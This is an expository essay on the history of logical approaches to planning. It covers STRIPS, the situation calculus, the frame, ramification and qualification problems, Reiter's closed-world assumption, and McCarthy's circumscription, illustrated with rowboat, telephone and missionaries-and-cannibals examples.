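# The Qualification Problem and Elaboration Tolerance: Early Logical Accounts of Planning in an Open World

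## What a planning model lists and what it leaves out

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. A planning program uses a model that describes the world and what each available action requires and brings about. Any such model is incomplete. A model of crossing a river by rowboat may list the boat, the rower and the oars but leave out a cracked rowlock. The qualification problem is that nobody can list in advance all the conditions under which a real action succeeds. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, encountered it when he tried to express common-sense knowledge in logic. Elaboration tolerance, a later idea of his, is the degree to which one can add a new fact, such as "the boat leaks", to a formal theory without rebuilding it.

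### A rowboat in STRIPS

STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, is an early planning program whose notation most later planning languages build on. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described it while they were still programming it, for a robot that had to find its way about and rearrange objects. An action in their scheme has a name with parameters, a set of preconditions, and effects in two lists. The add list holds the facts that become true. The delete list holds the facts that stop being true, or that nobody can vouch for any longer. Rowing looks like this:

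```
Row(x, y)
  preconditions:  At(Rower, x)   At(Boat, x)   Has(Rower, Oars)   Across(x, y)
  delete:         At(Rower, x)   At(Boat, x)
  add:            At(Rower, y)   At(Boat, y)
```

Here x and y are any two places, and Across(x, y) means that y is across the water from x. Suppose the rower and the oars are in a shed, the boat is at the near bank, and the goal is At(Rower, FarBank). Two more actions are available. PickUpOars(x) requires At(Rower, x) and At(Oars, x), deletes At(Oars, x) and adds Has(Rower, Oars). Walk(x, y) requires At(Rower, x) and a path from x to y, deletes At(Rower, x) and adds At(Rower, y).

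The planner starts from the difference between the present state and the goal (the rower is not on the far bank) and searches for an action whose add list would remove it. Row(NearBank, FarBank) would, but two of its preconditions fail at the start, since the rower is not at the near bank and does not hold the oars. Each becomes a new goal. Walking to the bank achieves the first, and picking up the oars achieves the second. The rower must pick up the oars before walking, because walking deletes At(Rower, Shed), which is a precondition for picking them up. The finished plan is PickUpOars(Shed), Walk(Shed, NearBank), Row(NearBank, FarBank). Nilsson and Fikes took this method of reducing differences from an older program, the General Problem Solver, and added a theorem prover to check whether the preconditions and the goal follow from the formulas that describe each state.

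They also distinguished a routine, the program that moves the robot, from an operator, the description the planner uses in its calculations. Applying an operator changes only a list of formulas. The planner's proof that three steps lead to the far bank is therefore only about these lists, and it remains correct even if the rowlock is cracked and the rower drifts downstream.

### The same action in the situation calculus

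A year earlier McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, had set out another way of writing actions, in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "if" and "for all". Their notation is the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one in full, so a theory contains only some facts about situations. A fact that may change from one situation to the next becomes a function of the situation, which they call a fluent: at(Boat, NearBank, s) is true or false depending on s. The expression result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that comes about when person p carries out action a in situation s. On the pattern of their axiom for opening a safe with a key, rowing becomes:

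```
for all x, y, s:
  at(Rower, x, s) ∧ at(Boat, x, s) ∧ has(Rower, Oars, s) ∧ across(x, y)
    →  at(Rower, y, result(Rower, row(x, y), s))
       ∧ at(Boat, y, result(Rower, row(x, y), s))
```

The sign ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". A plan is now a chain of situations, starting from S0:

```
S1 = result(Rower, pickup(Oars), S0)
S2 = result(Rower, walk(Shed, NearBank), S1)
S3 = result(Rower, row(NearBank, FarBank), S2)
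```

To show that the plan works is to prove at(Rower, FarBank, S3).

STRIPS describes one state at a time and produces the next by editing a list. Nilsson and Fikes deliberately moved this step out of the logic. In the situation calculus, one theory covers all situations, including those that never occur. McCarthy and Hayes give the example of a Mr. Smith who considers what would happen if he sold his car for $250 and therefore does not sell it.

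The rowing axiom, as a statement in logic, covers every situation s. In some situations where the rower, boat and oars are all at the near bank, the boat has a hole in it and the rower does not arrive, so the axiom is false if read literally. A STRIPS operator has the same defect, but it is harder to see because the operator is an instruction for editing a list, which can be useful or useless but can hardly be false.

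### Missing facts and new facts

Both notations leave nearly everything about the river unstated, and a planner needs some policy for what is missing. Raymond Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, set two policies side by side. Under the open-world assumption a fact counts as true or false only if one can prove it so, and otherwise it is unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, whenever no proof of a simple positive fact exists, its negation counts as true. His example is an airline's database: a clerk who finds no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103 concludes that the flight does not go there. At the river:

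```
Stated:    At(Boat, NearBank).
Question:  At(Canoe, NearBank)?    Closed world: no.    Open world: unknown.
```

The closed-world assumption lets a database leave out false facts, which far outnumber true ones. In Reiter's example of a small school with four teachers and three students, the database lists four facts about who teaches whom and omits eight about who does not. Reiter stressed that the assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain. With partial knowledge, it can produce a contradiction. If the rower knows only that the oars are in the shed or in the boat, neither location can be proved, so the assumption makes both false and the theory becomes inconsistent. Reiter showed that a consistent database remains consistent under the assumption if each of its statements has at most one positive part, a condition that excludes either-or facts like this one. The simplified form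 of STRIPS that became standard applies the assumption to the starting state, so any fact missing from the initial list is false.

Ordinary logic is also monotonic. As McCarthy states in *Circumscription* (1980), if a sentence q follows from a collection of sentences A, and B contains everything in A, then q follows from B. This holds because each line of a proof is a premise, an axiom, or follows from earlier lines, and no step requires a premise to be absent. Any proof from A is therefore also a proof from B.

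```
"Every boat floats" and "this is a boat" give:  "this floats".
Add "this boat is full of holes":               "this floats" still follows.
```

Adding that boats full of holes sink does not help either, because the theory then implies both that the boat floats and that it does not, and every sentence follows from a contradiction. Under the closed-world assumption, by contrast, adding At(Canoe, NearBank) to the list at the river removes the earlier conclusion that there was no canoe. Reasoning in which a new fact can cancel an old conclusion is called nonmonotonic, and people reason this way about boats without noticing. McCarthy tried to make such reasoning exact with circumscription, a rule for assuming that there are no obstacles except those the known facts require.

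### Frame, ramification, qualification

The proof of at(Rower, FarBank, S3) in fact fails on the axioms so far. Rowing requires that the rower have the oars in S2, after the walk. The axiom for picking them up gives him the oars in S1, and no sentence rules out that he loses them by walking. McCarthy and Hayes ran into this with a telephone: they could not prove that a person who looks up a number in the phone book still has the telephone afterwards. With n actions and m fluents, they observed, one might have to write down mn statements that a certain action leaves a certain fluent alone. The little river model has three actions and four things that can change (where the rower is, where the boat is, where the oars are lying, whether the rower holds them). That makes twelve pairs. The actions change five of them, and the other seven each need a sentence to the effect that nothing happens.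 How to state all this economically is the frame problem. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* notes that many philosophers hear a larger question in the name, whether anyone can limit the reasoning needed to work out an action's consequences.)

Nilsson and Fikes dealt with it through a convention in which an operator lists only the relations it affects and the planner assumes the rest are unchanged. The STRIPS plan therefore needed no statement about keeping hold of the oars. The convention suits a rather restricted world. The survey *Logic-based reasoning about actions and plans in AI* describes the classical framework as one with a single agent, where only actions change things, and course notes from York University add that the STRIPS approach breaks down when information is incomplete.

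If a lantern is in the boat before the crossing, the list contains In(Lantern, Boat) and At(Lantern, NearBank). After Row, the lantern should be on the far bank, but Row's delete list does not mention lanterns, so the convention that dealt with the frame problem keeps At(Lantern, NearBank), which is now false. This is the ramification problem of how to state an action's indirect effects without listing each one. Adding the lantern to Row's lists fixes only that case, and any other object in the boat would need the same treatment. A general law covers them all, such as the one McCarthy and Hayes give for location, which says that in every situation, if x is in y and y is in z, then x is in z. Once the boat is at the far bank with the lantern still in it, the lantern's new location follows. Nilsson and Fikes also had a remedy, which was to store a derived fact together with the basic facts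 it depends on and drop it when one of those was removed.

The qualification problem concerns anything that could prevent a river crossing. McCarthy's list for a rowboat begins with the requirements that the oars and rowlocks be present and unbroken and fit each other, and he remarks that however long the list grows, anyone can think of another requirement. If a planner must establish every precondition before it concludes anything, each added precondition reduces what it can conclude, until the rule for using a boat almost never applies.

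Winslett (1988) states the three problems as questions about which facts remain true when an agent acts, which facts must change, and when it is reasonable to assume that the action will succeed. Given the full laws of a domain, one can derive answers to the first two questions, whereas the third is about when an assumption is justified.

In practice, the qualification and ramification problems overlap. In *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, McIlraith (1997) points out that general laws about states both define indirect effects and impose further preconditions. One such law might be that two things chained together stay next to each other. If a boat is chained to a second boat, taking the first across the river also moves the second, which is an indirect effect. If the boat is instead chained to a post in the bank, it cannot cross, so being free of the post is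 a precondition. The law is the same in both cases, and it does not determine whether the chained object follows the boat or holds it back.

### Unknown values and unlisted conditions

Open-world planning is planning by an agent whose model may lack objects, properties, preconditions or effects that matter. "Open" has a broader meaning here than in Reiter's work, because the agent's vocabulary may itself be too small. In Reiter's open world, the predicates and the names of things are fixed, and the only uncertainty is which sentences formed from them are true.

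An agent can therefore be ignorant in two different ways, and McCarthy and Hayes's paper contains an example of each. The first example is a safe whose combination a person does not know. The paper's theory has one term for the combination and another for the person's idea of it, and the person knows the combination when the two are equal. Because the theory has a term for the combination even when the person does not know it, a plan can include a step to find it out. In the same way, a plan can consist of looking up a telephone number and then dialling it. Whether the oars are in the shed is also this kind of unknown. The planner can include a step to look in the shed, then plan to row if the oars are there and walk round by the bridge if they are not. Such planning may take a lot of computation, but it is clear what to compute.

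The paper later returns to the same telephone call, but now the page with the number may be missing from the book, or the telephone system may be out of order. The premises mentioned neither pages nor the state of the system, so a planner working from them has no unknown to fill in, no check to schedule and no branch to prepare. The model of Row omits the cracked rowlock in the same way. The planner leaves it out of the calculation entirely, rather than treating it as an unlikely event. The closed-world assumption doesn't rule out a cracked rowlock either, because it settles only sentences that the model's vocabulary can form, and none of those mentions a rowlock. The rower sets out as if the rowlock were sound, although neither he nor any rule of inference concluded that it was.

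Assigning a probability of 0.9 to "the oars are in the shed" is a good way to handle an unknown value. McCarthy doubted that probabilities help with unlisted conditions, because people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they set up any sample space in which a bridge or a sea monster could have a probability. His argument is not quite conclusive, since one can give Row a five per cent chance of failing for any reason, which covers the rowlock without naming it. But the rower cannot tell from this what to inspect or mend, and somebody has to obtain the figure. McCarthy and Hayes had already objected that the information needed for such numbers is not ordinarily available.

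A condition can move from one kind of ignorance to the other. Once somebody mentions rowlocks, a modeller can add Sound(Rowlock) to the preconditions of Row, and from then on the state of the rowlock is an unknown value that the rower can check. If the river floods the next day, the modeller has another condition to add. The modeller can add any unlisted condition this way, but the list will never be complete. It matters a good deal who adds the condition (a programmer, a bystander, or the agent itself after a failed crossing) and how much of the old theory has to change.

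McCarthy and the logicians who took up his problem worked mainly on unlisted conditions, using toy problems about crossing rivers and stacking blocks. Agents built on language models now act in web browsers and other people's software, where no one has written down the preconditions. To assess how far the logicians foresaw the difficulty these agents face, we need to judge their description of it separately from their remedies, because they could have described it accurately and still left nothing that would help an agent with a broken rowlock.

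## 1959–1977: why the conditions for an action cannot all be listed

In 1959 McCarthy published *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper he had read the year before at a symposium on the mechanization of thought processes in Teddington, England. In it he proposed a program called the advice taker, which would store sentences of a logical language and deduce further sentences from them. Whenever it deduced a sentence of the form do(X), it would do X. Anyone could change its behavior by telling it another fact, without knowing how the program worked.

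He worked through one example, a person sitting at a desk at home who wants to get to the airport. Slightly abridged, the premises are:

```
Facts:  at(I, desk)        at(desk, home)       at(car, home)
        at(home, county)   at(airport, county)
        walkable(home)     drivable(county)     want(at(I, airport))

Rules:  at(x,y), at(y,z)  →  at(x,z)
        walkable(x), at(y,x), at(z,x), at(I,y)  →  can(go(y,z,walking))
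        drivable(x), at(y,x), at(z,x), at(car,y), at(I,car)  →  can(go(y,z,driving))
        did(go(x,y,z))  →  at(I,y)
```

I am at the desk, the desk and the car are both at home, and home is walkable, so I can walk from the desk to the car, which puts me at the car. The car is at home, home and the airport are both in the county, and the county is drivable, so I can then drive from home to the airport. A few more rules join these steps into a sequence and make the program take the first step of any sequence that ends in something wanted. The program deduces do(go(desk, car, walking)) and carries out that action.

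The driving rule has five conditions, and none of them concerns fuel, a key, a battery or the state of the road.

### Bar-Hillel's objection

The proceedings include the discussion after the talk, with a long attack by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician who had worked on machine translation. He said the paper belonged in the Journal of Half-Baked Ideas, which the statistician I. J. Good had recently proposed. He argued that if "at" means something like being in the immediate neighbourhood of a thing, the relation is not transitive, or everything would be in the neighbourhood of everything else. He asked how a machine with millions of facts in its memory would pick out the few it needed. He found it incredible that the instruction to walk to the car could follow from these premises by sound deduction, since a taxi might be cheaper or the traveller might cancel the flight. The premises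 also left out time, although the right action depends on the hour, the departure time, the distance and the speed of the car, among thousands of other things. To make the argument sound, he said, one would have to make it many orders of magnitude more complex.

McCarthy replied that "at" was only a handy label for the relation between a place and a larger place that contains it, and that he had meant the example as a way of thinking about kinds of reasoning, not as a practical problem. He explained that he had left out the premise that one can drive from home to the airport because a county with n places would need n(n−1)/2 such sentences. Nobody has them all in memory, so giving them to the machine would be cheating. He granted that a practical model would have to be more complex, but held that the small example already showed the conceptual difficulties and that adding complexity would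 be easy once somebody had solved them.

Bar-Hillel's complaints are of different kinds. A cheaper taxi affects which plan to choose, but not whether walking to the car and driving will get the traveller there. A flat battery makes the driving rule false. His "thousands of other things" come closest to the flat battery problem, but he treated the missing premises as a matter of quantity, as if adding enough of them would solve it. McCarthy was right that the difficulty was already present in a toy case. Ten years later he found it in a single telephone call, where it proved hard to solve.

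### A telephone call in 1969

McCarthy and Hayes wrote their paper on the situation calculus partly in answer to Bar-Hillel, who had said that the 1959 proposal rested on philosophical presuppositions. They agreed and listed some of them, including that the physical world exists and that a program can get information about it through its senses. They also set a strict standard for what a program must know: its information is adequate for a problem if the sentences it holds logically imply that a certain strategy will solve the problem. The reasoning program they imagined looks for a strategy that it can prove will work and then executes it.

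The telephone example makes that standard hard to meet. Earlier in the paper, McCarthy and Hayes had assumed that if a person p looks up q's number in the book, p will know it, and that if p dials the number, p will be in conversation with q. They then list seven exceptions: someone may have torn out the page, p may be blind, someone may have inked out the number, the company may have printed it wrongly, q may have got the telephone only recently, the system may be out of order, or q may suddenly be incapacitated.

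In four of these cases p fails to get a number and will presumably notice. A misprint is worse, because p believes that he knows the number and rings a stranger. In the last two cases p has the correct number but the call fails. Some exceptions therefore affect the law about looking up and others the law about dialling, and finding one gives a person little idea of where to expect the next. McCarthy and Hayes point out that one can add a condition to exclude each of the seven, but that anyone can think of as many further difficulties as they like, which makes it impractical to exclude them one by one.

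Even if the law excluded all seven difficulties, it would be false, because an eighth could occur. It would also hardly ever apply, like the overloaded rule for the rowboat.

Their proposal was to weaken what the law claims. They add three operators to the logic, normally, consistent and probably, with rules for extending a list of sentences σ:

```
1. Add any logical consequence of the sentences in σ.
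2. If Φ is consistent with σ, add consistent(Φ).
3. From normally(Φ) and consistent(Φ), add probably(Φ).
4. From Φ, add probably(Φ).
5. If Φ follows from Φ1, ..., Φn, then probably(Φ) follows
   from probably(Φ1), ..., probably(Φn).
```

Rule 2 is unusual because it depends on everything in σ and on what σ lacks, whereas an ordinary rule of inference depends on only one or two earlier lines. To allow such a rule, they define a "formal literature", a language with a history, in which the sentences already said determine which sentence may come next. They admit that nobody can compute rule 2 as it stands, because no general procedure decides whether a set of first-order sentences is consistent. They suggest a weaker version that accepts Φ when some particular proof procedure can show it to be consistent.

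Talk(p, q, s) means that p is in conversation with q after dialling q's number in situation s. C stands for Talk(p, q, s0), where s0 is the initial situation.

```
a. at(q, home(q), s0)                                     given
b. for all p, q, s: at(q, home(q), s) → normally(Talk(p, q, s))   given
c. normally(C)                                            from a, b
d. consistent(C)                                          rule 2
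e. probably(C)                                            rule 3
```

None of the seven exceptions appears anywhere. Now suppose the program is also given two more sentences:

```
f. kaput(Phone-system, s0)
g. for all p, q, s: kaput(Phone-system, s) → ¬Talk(p, q, s)
```

Lines f and g imply that C is false. C is therefore no longer consistent with the list, so rule 2 does not yield line d, and line e cannot be derived without it. Adding the new fact blocks the conclusion even though the law in line b is unchanged, so the reasoning is nonmonotonic.

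The timing of new information matters, though, because the five rules only add sentences. If the program is told that the system is kaput after it has already derived probably(C), line e stays on the list. Rule 4 turns the newly proved ¬C into probably(¬C), and rule 5 combines probably(C) and probably(¬C) into probably(false). McCarthy and Hayes expected this and said it should start a search for a contradiction, but they did not describe the search or say which sentence should be removed as a result.

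The same trouble can arise when no fact is wrong. Take a lottery with a thousand tickets, one of which wins. Each ticket normally loses, and its losing is consistent with the other facts, so the program concludes of each ticket that it probably loses. Rule 5 then yields that probably all of them lose, which contradicts the fact that one wins. The operator "probably" does not weaken as conclusions are combined, so if each step of a hundred-step plan probably works, the program concludes that the whole plan probably works.

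Line f alone would not have blocked the conclusion that the program will talk to q. The program also needs line g, which says that a kaput phone system carries no conversations. If someone instead reports that a storm has brought down the phone lines, and the theory contains no law about storms, the program will add the report to its list and still conclude that it will talk to q. The 1969 rules let the theory draw conclusions without listing the exceptions first, but it still needs a law about each exception by the time that exception occurs.

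McCarthy and Hayes warned that these ideas were very tentative and "may prove useless, especially in their present form". But they insisted that the impossibility of naming everything that may go wrong was an important problem, and that somebody would have to develop a formalism for it. They also remarked in passing that similar treatment might resolve many of the difficulties behind the frame problem.

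### The man at the river and the man with the puzzle book

By April 1972 McCarthy had moved to a different example, which he kept for the rest of his career. His draft memo *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (1972) takes up an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people and needs only one to row it. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat the missionaries there.

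Programs had solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle for years. Three numbers describe each state, counting the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, and the task is to get from 331 to 000. There are five possible moves, one for each way of filling the boat, and a solution takes eleven crossings. In his *Notes on the Missionaries and Cannibals* (1978), McCarthy counts only 32 possible triples, few enough for any search to find the answer. He accepted the triples as a device for searching, but objected that this formulation is "not the problem but the solution". Whoever wrote down the triples had already decided that only those three numbers matter. For McCarthy, the hard part was reaching that decision from the story and general knowledge of rivers and boats.

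The bridge comes in here. One can meet the problem in two ways, McCarthy writes, as a man whom a party of missionaries asks for advice on the river bank, or as a man reading a puzzle. The man on the bank would be inclined to ask whether there is a bridge. The reader of the puzzle would dismiss the question as against the spirit of the thing. The sentences that describe the problem are the same in both cases, and none of them mentions a bridge or denies that there is one. So whatever allows the reader to ignore bridges, it is not something he deduced from the text. (By November 1976, in McCarthy's draft *Minimal Entailment* (1976), the polite enquirer had become a heckler, a "dunce" who proposes the bridge and then much else.)

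The memo then formalizes the puzzle in logic, using sets of missionaries and cannibals and an axiom for rowing in the style of the 1969 paper. Under this axiom, if a situation is safe and a party of one or two is at a bank with the boat, then after rowing the party and the boat are at the opposite bank. The axiom has no conditions about oars or leaks. McCarthy concedes that his solutions are less honest than one would like, because the general knowledge in them is a bit too well suited to this one puzzle. He also wonders whether the people should move like chess pieces, since puzzle solvers give little thought to their motives, but someone who met them in the jungle might have to.

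The rowing axiom contains a mistake. It states that after a crossing, everybody who was not in the boat is at the bank the boat has just left. This is correct for people who were standing there, but it moves those on the other side back across the water without a boat. After any crossing the axiom describes, one or two people are on one bank and the remaining four or five are on the other, so no sequence of crossings gets all six over. McCarthy was trying to say in half a line that rowing leaves the others where they were. The frame problem is usually described as a matter of too many sentences, but here it arose from a single sentence in a draft about six people and two places.

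The memo does not explain how the puzzle reader comes to rule out the bridge. *Minimal Models* (1975), a page of notes from the end of that year, gives a first answer. On hearing the puzzle, people conclude that they have been told all the relevant facts, and therefore that there is no bridge and that the boat is normal, meaning nothing is wrong with it. McCarthy wanted a method by which programs could jump to the same conclusion, and called it risky but often right. Unlike the telephone example, the note puts the missing bridge and the sound boat side by side. A bridge would make a better plan available, as Bar-Hillel's taxi did, while a hole in the boat would spoil the existing plan. A program that can only assume that what it knows is all there is would treat both the same way, as things nobody mentioned.

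### The problem gets its name

McCarthy (1977) named the qualification problem in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture to the field's main international conference. By epistemological he meant the part of artificial intelligence that studies what facts about the world are available to an observer, how a computer can represent them, and what conclusions one may legitimately draw, leaving aside how to search for those conclusions efficiently. To test whether a theory is adequate, he adapted the 1959 machine into a robot that stores its inputs as sentences in memory and emits the output X whenever it deduces the sentence "I should emit output X now". A theory is epistemologically inadequate if no program, however fast, could reach the goal by the deductions the theory allows. He believed that most formalisms then in use failed this test for general intelligence.

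The lecture has an odd and rather effective order. McCarthy starts with problems in their full generality, then makes them easier by assuming away each difficulty once he has described it. He begins with other people, whose wishes one may have to work out, and then takes up the need to find things out along the way. (He remarks that an experienced air traveller rarely asks beforehand how to change flights at an airport, trusting that the information will be there when he needs it.) Next come events that happen at the same time, the shapes of objects, and how they look to a camera. This leaves a single state that changes one event at a time, as in the rowboat and telephone examples. He reaches the frame problem only at this point, followed directly by what he calls the qualification problem, which remains even after the harder difficulties have been assumed away.

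He again uses the boat in the puzzle as his example. In its simplest form, common knowledge about boats is that if a boat is at one point on the shore, some things get into it, somebody propels it to another point on the shore, and the things get out, then they are at that other point. This is too rigid to be true, since a rowboat may leak or have no oars. One can amend the rule to cover these cases, but a critic then demands the further condition that no passing hawk drops a cow turd on the vertical exhaust stack of a diesel boat, or raises some other event that nobody has thought of before.

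The hawk is a better example than the telephone's seven failures, because a reader could take those seven for a checklist and think that extending it was progress. The hawk was on no list, and no sensible person would have put it on one, yet a reader can accept it at once as a reason why the boat might stop. People can evidently recognise an obstacle without having stored it beforehand as one.

What one needs to be able to say, according to McCarthy, is that the boat can serve for crossing the water "unless something prevents it". The difference from the amended law is easy to see when both are set out:

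```
Amended law:   boat at x ∧ things aboard ∧ propelled to y
               ∧ has oars ∧ no leak ∧ stack clear ∧ ...    →  things at y

"Unless":      boat at x ∧ things aboard ∧ propelled to y
               ∧ nothing prevents the crossing             →  things at y
```

The amended law can never be finished, but the other law is complete, and even plausibly true, because its last condition, that nothing prevents the crossing, covers the hawk without mentioning hawks. In 1969 the qualification was an operator applied to the conclusion, and the rules of the system determined when it applied. In this law it is a condition, written in ordinary logic, about things that may or may not exist in the world, so one can ask whether something prevents the crossing and answer that a leak does.

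But this only moves the difficulty. To use the law, a program must establish that nothing prevents the crossing, and the facts it holds will not normally prove that, since nobody is willing to delimit in advance what might prevent it. McCarthy says that the problem of "proving or at least conjecturing" that nothing prevents the use of the boat remains, and he offers circumscription, introduced later in the same lecture, as a candidate for the conjecturing. With that he gave up the standard of 1969, under which a program acts on a strategy that it can prove will succeed. A robot that rows because it has guessed that nothing is in the way may be wrong, and McCarthy accepted that risk because he thought people reason the same way and make the same mistakes.

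McCarthy also turned the passing remark of 1969 about frames into a stronger claim. He suggested that the frame problem may be a subcase of the qualification problem, so that a good solution to the qualification problem might also solve the frame problem. He did not work this out in the lecture, and he said that the reduction had not yet been fully carried out. But "the boat gets across unless something prevents it" has the same form as "the lantern stays where it is unless something moves it". If a program could safely conjecture that nothing prevents the crossing, it seems it could just as safely conjecture that nothing has moved the lantern, and nobody would have to write a separate sentence for every action that leaves lanterns alone.

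## 1977–1986: circumscription, or assuming that nothing unmentioned is in the way

After the 1977 lecture, programs still needed a way to conjecture that nothing prevents the use of a boat. McCarthy set one out in full in his 1980 paper on circumscription, introducing it with an argument over the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Someone hears the puzzle, thinks for a while, and suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. The puzzle mentions no bridge, but he points out that nothing in it rules one out. The poser then excludes bridges, so the solver proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse, then having two people row while the rest hang on to the outside of the boat. McCarthy calls him an inventive dunce. When the poser gives up and tells him the solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, and then that a sea monster might swallow it.

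The dunce is annoying because he is logically right. McCarthy gives two reasons why the usual three-number state space, worked out by Saul Amarel, cannot be deduced from the puzzle. First, the text does not say how boats work, or even that rowing people across leaves their number unchanged. Adding common knowledge about boats would fix that. Second, the enlarged set of sentences would still be true in a world with a bridge or a leaky boat, and a conclusion follows logically only if it holds in every world where the premises do. One could also add that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat, but McCarthy considers this cheating because people manage without it. He suspects that the only version without loopholes would amount to writing out Amarel's state space in English.

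An earlier form of circumscription, which McCarthy had called minimal inference, assumed that the only objects are those the facts require. This rules out the bridge, the helicopter and the sea monster, but it also rules out the oars, since the puzzle does not mention them either. McCarthy's solution is to keep the "unless something prevents it" law of 1977 and to assume that there are as few such obstacles as the facts allow. A lack of oars, or anything else wrong with the boat, would be an obstacle. By assuming that nothing is wrong with the boat, the solver also assumes that it has whatever oars it needs, without the puzzle having to mention them.

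McCarthy thought the statement "a boat can be used unless something prevents it" was useful in reasoning because it suggests forming a plan to use the boat. He admitted that it is empty as a claim about which boats are usable, since it means only that a boat can be used unless it can't. His approach requires treating "something wrong with the boat" as a thing one can refer to and count. He expected philosophers to dislike this, and challenged them to express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" in their favorite formalism without doing so.

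### The schema

McCarthy wrote circumscription as a schema, a pattern that yields a different sentence for each way of filling in a blank:

```
[ A(Φ)  ∧  for all x: (Φ(x) → P(x)) ]   →   for all x: (P(x) → Φ(x))
```

P is the property to keep as rare as possible, and A is a single sentence that joins all the facts the reasoner takes into account. Φ (the Greek letter phi) is a placeholder that the reasoner may replace with any description the language can express, and A(Φ) is A with every P replaced by Φ. The left side requires that Φ fit all the stated facts about P and that everything with Φ also have P. If both conditions hold, the right side allows the reasoner to conclude that everything with P also has Φ, so P and Φ apply to exactly the same things. Put loosely, if a narrower property would satisfy the facts, P is no wider than that property.

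Suppose the facts say only that the rowboat is a boat and the canoe is a boat, and P is the property of being a boat:

```
A:         Boat(Rowboat) ∧ Boat(Canoe)
Choose:    Φ(x) means "x = Rowboat or x = Canoe"
A(Φ):      the rowboat is one of these two, and so is the canoe      true
Φ → P:     each of these two is a boat                               true
Result:    every boat is the rowboat or the canoe
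```

If Boat(Raft) is added, A(Φ) also requires the raft to be the rowboat or the canoe. That cannot be proved, so the result can no longer be derived, and the reasoning is nonmonotonic as intended.

McCarthy added the condition that everything with Φ has P after suggestions from Ashok Chandra and Patrick Hayes. It keeps the method from failing on either-or facts. If the rower knows only that the oars are in the shed or in the boat, the schema without this condition would run into the same contradiction as Reiter's closed-world assumption. "Is the shed" fits the either-or fact, so the shed would be the only place with oars, but "is the boat" fits it equally well, so the boat would also be the only place with oars. With the condition, each choice of Φ gives only a conditional. If the oars are in the shed, they are nowhere else, and the same holds for the boat. The reasoner concludes that exactly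 one of the two places has oars but stays undecided about which. This rules out one oar in each place, which a rower might have preferred to leave open.

McCarthy also claims that circumscription has an advantage over the default rules that many programs of the time used, which draw conclusions about one named object at a time. With such a rule, a program can conclude that each block it knows about is not on block A, but it needs a separate rule to conclude that no block is on A. Similarly, a rower needs to know that nothing prevents the crossing, and ruling out particular obstacles one by one doesn't establish that.

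### Minimal models

The schema has a counterpart in terms of models. A model of a set of facts is a collection of objects, together with a specification of which objects have which properties, that makes all the facts true. McCarthy compares two models only if they have the same objects and agree on every property except P. One model is smaller than the other if the objects that have P in it are only some of those that have P in the other. A model is minimal if no model is smaller, and a sentence is minimally entailed if it is true in every minimal model.

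McCarthy proves that any sentence a program derives by circumscription is minimally entailed, meaning that it is true in all minimal models of the facts. Suppose an instance of the schema were false in a minimal model. Then some Φ would meet both conditions on the left of the schema but hold of only some of the things P holds of. Letting P apply only to those things would give a smaller model of the same facts, so the original model was not minimal. McCarthy does not claim the reverse, and he notes that minimal models need not exist. For example, suppose that among the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, P holds of some number, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n. Removing the lowest number from P always gives a smaller model.

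McCarthy's example of an action is moving one block onto another. The program has a law that the move works unless something prevents it, and three sentences about what can prevent it: one of the two things is not a block, something is lying on one of them, or the first block is too heavy. The program circumscribes "prevents" in these three sentences, taking Φ to be a property that nothing has. It concludes that if both things are blocks, both are clear, and the first is not too heavy, then nothing prevents the move. To show that the blocks are clear, it circumscribes "on" in its one fact about what is on what. It may need another circumscription for the weight. The plan rests on two or three conjectures, and McCarthy says that the one about obstacles is only as good as the program's search for relevant statements.

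The program leaves the law about moving out of the facts when it circumscribes "prevents". It has to, because the 1980 definition compares only models that agree on everything except the predicate being minimized. With the law included, every model in which the move fails must contain an obstacle. No model could have the same failure without an obstacle, so minimizing "prevents" would not rule out the failure.

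### One predicate for everything abnormal

McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, removed this restriction. A draft under the same title, McCarthy (1985), shows the new definition at work. The reasoner now chooses what to minimize and, separately, which predicates may change in the process:

```
A(P)  ∧  for all P':  [ A(P') ∧ for all x: (E(P',x) → E(P,x)) ]
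                         →  for all x: (E(P',x) ↔ E(P,x))
```

P now stands for a list of predicates that may vary, and E for the formula to minimize. P' is any alternative choice of which things satisfy those predicates. Under the definition, the facts hold, and no alternative satisfies them while making E true of strictly fewer things. McCarthy compares this to a minimization problem in calculus, where one quantity is minimized, some quantities vary to achieve the minimum, and the rest are fixed parameters.

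Nearly every application in the paper minimizes the same predicate, Ab, for "abnormal". Any number of common-sense rules can then take the form "unless x is abnormal, ...". An ostrich is abnormal as a flier but normal as a thing with feathers, so McCarthy applies Ab to an aspect of an object rather than to the object itself, and writes "aspect 1 of x", "aspect 2 of x" and so on. He admits that these aspects are unintuitive and somewhat of a blemish.

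McCarthy's main example is the ability of birds to fly. Things in general normally cannot fly, birds are abnormal in that respect and normally can, and ostriches are abnormal as birds and normally cannot. If Ab and "flies" may vary, exactly the birds that are not ostriches fly. If "bird" and the names of the species may vary too, it follows under circumscription that there are no birds, because every bird is an exception to the rule that things don't fly and circumscription minimizes exceptions. The result improves once the facts name some particular birds, such as a canary Tweety and an ostrich Joe. McCarthy's intuition was that one settles what is a bird before asking what flies, so "bird" should be a parameter, held fixed while Ab is minimized.

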